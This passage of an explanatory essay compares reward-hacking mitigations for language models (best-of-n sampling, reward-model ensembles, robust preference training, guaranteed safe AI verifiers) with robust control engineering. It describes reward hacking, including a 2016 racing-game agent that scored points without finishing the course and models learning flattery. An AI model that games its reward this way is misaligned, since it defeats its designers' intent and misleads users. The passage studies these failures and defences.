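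This supports the theory, but some of the improvement might come from keeping the policy closer to the reference, which a larger β would also do. The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, and β was 1 throughout, so a higher order also meant a stronger penalty. The judge was another reward model and could share the first one's mistakes.

A simpler safeguard is to draw n answers from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score. No answer then becomes more than n times as likely as before. With n at 16, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance stays below 16 in a billion. Zhang and colleagues show that the average score under this method grows only slowly with n, even with heavy tails.

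### Several reward models at once

A designer can also build the set of rewards directly by training several reward models, then judge each answer by its lowest score, which is worst-case choice over a short list. Suppose three reward models score one answer 5, 5 and 4.8, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6 to 4.9, but the first has the higher minimum, 4.8 to 1. Using the minimum helps when the models make different mistakes. If all three have learned from the same comparisons that long answers are good, a long but useless answer might score 9, 9 and 8.5 and win under either rule.

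Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Engineers face the same problem in robust control when the set of models they guard against is too small to include the true system.

Distributionally robust preference training applies worst-case reasoning one step earlier, to the people whose comparisons train the system. Suppose 80% of them would give a long answer 10 points and a short one 6, while the other 20% would give 2 and 6. The long answer has the higher average, 8.4 to 6, but training for the worst-off group favours the short one, because its lowest score is 6 rather than 2. The groups' preferences come close to a true set of objectives, since the groups may want different things without either being mistaken. But the method assumes that a point means the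 same to both groups, which is the same problem of units that arose when a single person averaged over two goals.

Each method covers only the errors its designer thought to include. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes a different kind of penalty, states that its theory considers only "certain specific kinds of reward hacking". Users who rely too much on the method may miss other kinds, so the paper advises monitoring for those separately.

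### What the reward designer lacks

An engineer centres her set of plants on a nominal model that she has fitted to measurements. A reward designer has a learned reward and a reference policy, but neither is as well grounded a centre. The reward model predicts which answers people choose, and people may choose flattery, in which case more comparisons would only estimate the wrong thing more precisely. The reference policy is the language model before this training, and developers train it further because they aren't satisfied with how it behaves. Penalising departures from the reference policy limits the damage from a bad reward, but gives no reason to think that the policy's behaviour is good.

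An engineer can measure how far the plant strays from her model. The nearest equivalent for a reward is to compare its scores with careful human judgements on a sample of answers. This could give an estimate of the correlation ρ or the standard deviation of the error. But the human judgements are themselves in doubt, and if the error has a heavy tail, an ordinary sample will probably miss the answers that matter most. In practice, as Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a chosen value. Engineers used the weights in the quadratic cost in much the same way, adjusting them until the result looked right.

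Hansen and Sargent use detection error probabilities to choose θ. Reward designers have no established counterpart, though they could start by calculating similar error rates for reward functions. Suppose people would prefer the first of two answers 62% of the time under one reward function and would be indifferent under another. After 100 comparisons, a statistician would pick the wrong reward function about 11% of the time.

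The calculation is of little use for kinds of answer that people have not compared. Ten thousand comparisons involve 20,000 answers, and a kind of answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times has only a 2% chance of appearing among them. If two reward functions disagree only about that kind of answer, the statistician's error stays close to 50%, however large the disagreement. In Hansen and Sargent's problem, a distortion that is hard to detect has a small relative entropy, which limits the harm it can do when losses are well behaved, but a reward error can be both undetectable and enormous. The penalty on the policy therefore has to limit the harm, by keeping the language model near the kinds of answer that people have judged.

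### Verifying behaviour in an uncertain world

Some researchers would rather keep the goal fixed and, as in robust control, put the uncertainty in the model of the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model, or at least bound the chance that it doesn't. The world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, for instance as a set of possible probabilities.

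Suppose a laboratory robot makes 100 chemical transfers per shift, and its specification allows at most a 1% chance of a spill per shift. If the chance of a spill is at most 0.005% per transfer, the chance per shift is at most 0.5% and the robot passes. If the chance could be as high as 0.02% per transfer, the chance per shift could be about 2% and the robot fails. The designer can then slow the robot down or gather more evidence about how often it spills. This is a form of the robust performance test from control engineering, and measurements can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

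A specification also requires less of its author than a full reward function does. People who disagree about what the robot should work on may still agree that it shouldn't spill chemicals. If they are unsure how strict to be, they can choose the strictest limit the robot can meet, as an engineer can with a requirement to reduce errors.

The approach offers no protection if the specification leaves something out. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, reported that an agent trained to play a racing video game achieved a high score without completing the course. Kwa and colleagues cite this case as an example of a misspecified reward. The game itself was the plant, and the agent had trained on it directly, so the failure involved no error about how the world would respond. A verifier with the game's exact code would have approved the agent under the specification "reach a high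 score" and rejected it under "finish the course". A larger set of possible transitions might have made the agent more cautious, but it would still have been pursuing points.

For a race, the missing requirement is easy to state once someone has watched the agent play. It is harder to specify that a language model must not mislead its users. The world model would have to cover what users believe and how an answer changes their beliefs, and the specification would have to define when a change counts as misleading. Experiments could reduce uncertainty about the world model, but people would have to decide what they mean by "misleading" to reduce uncertainty about the specification.
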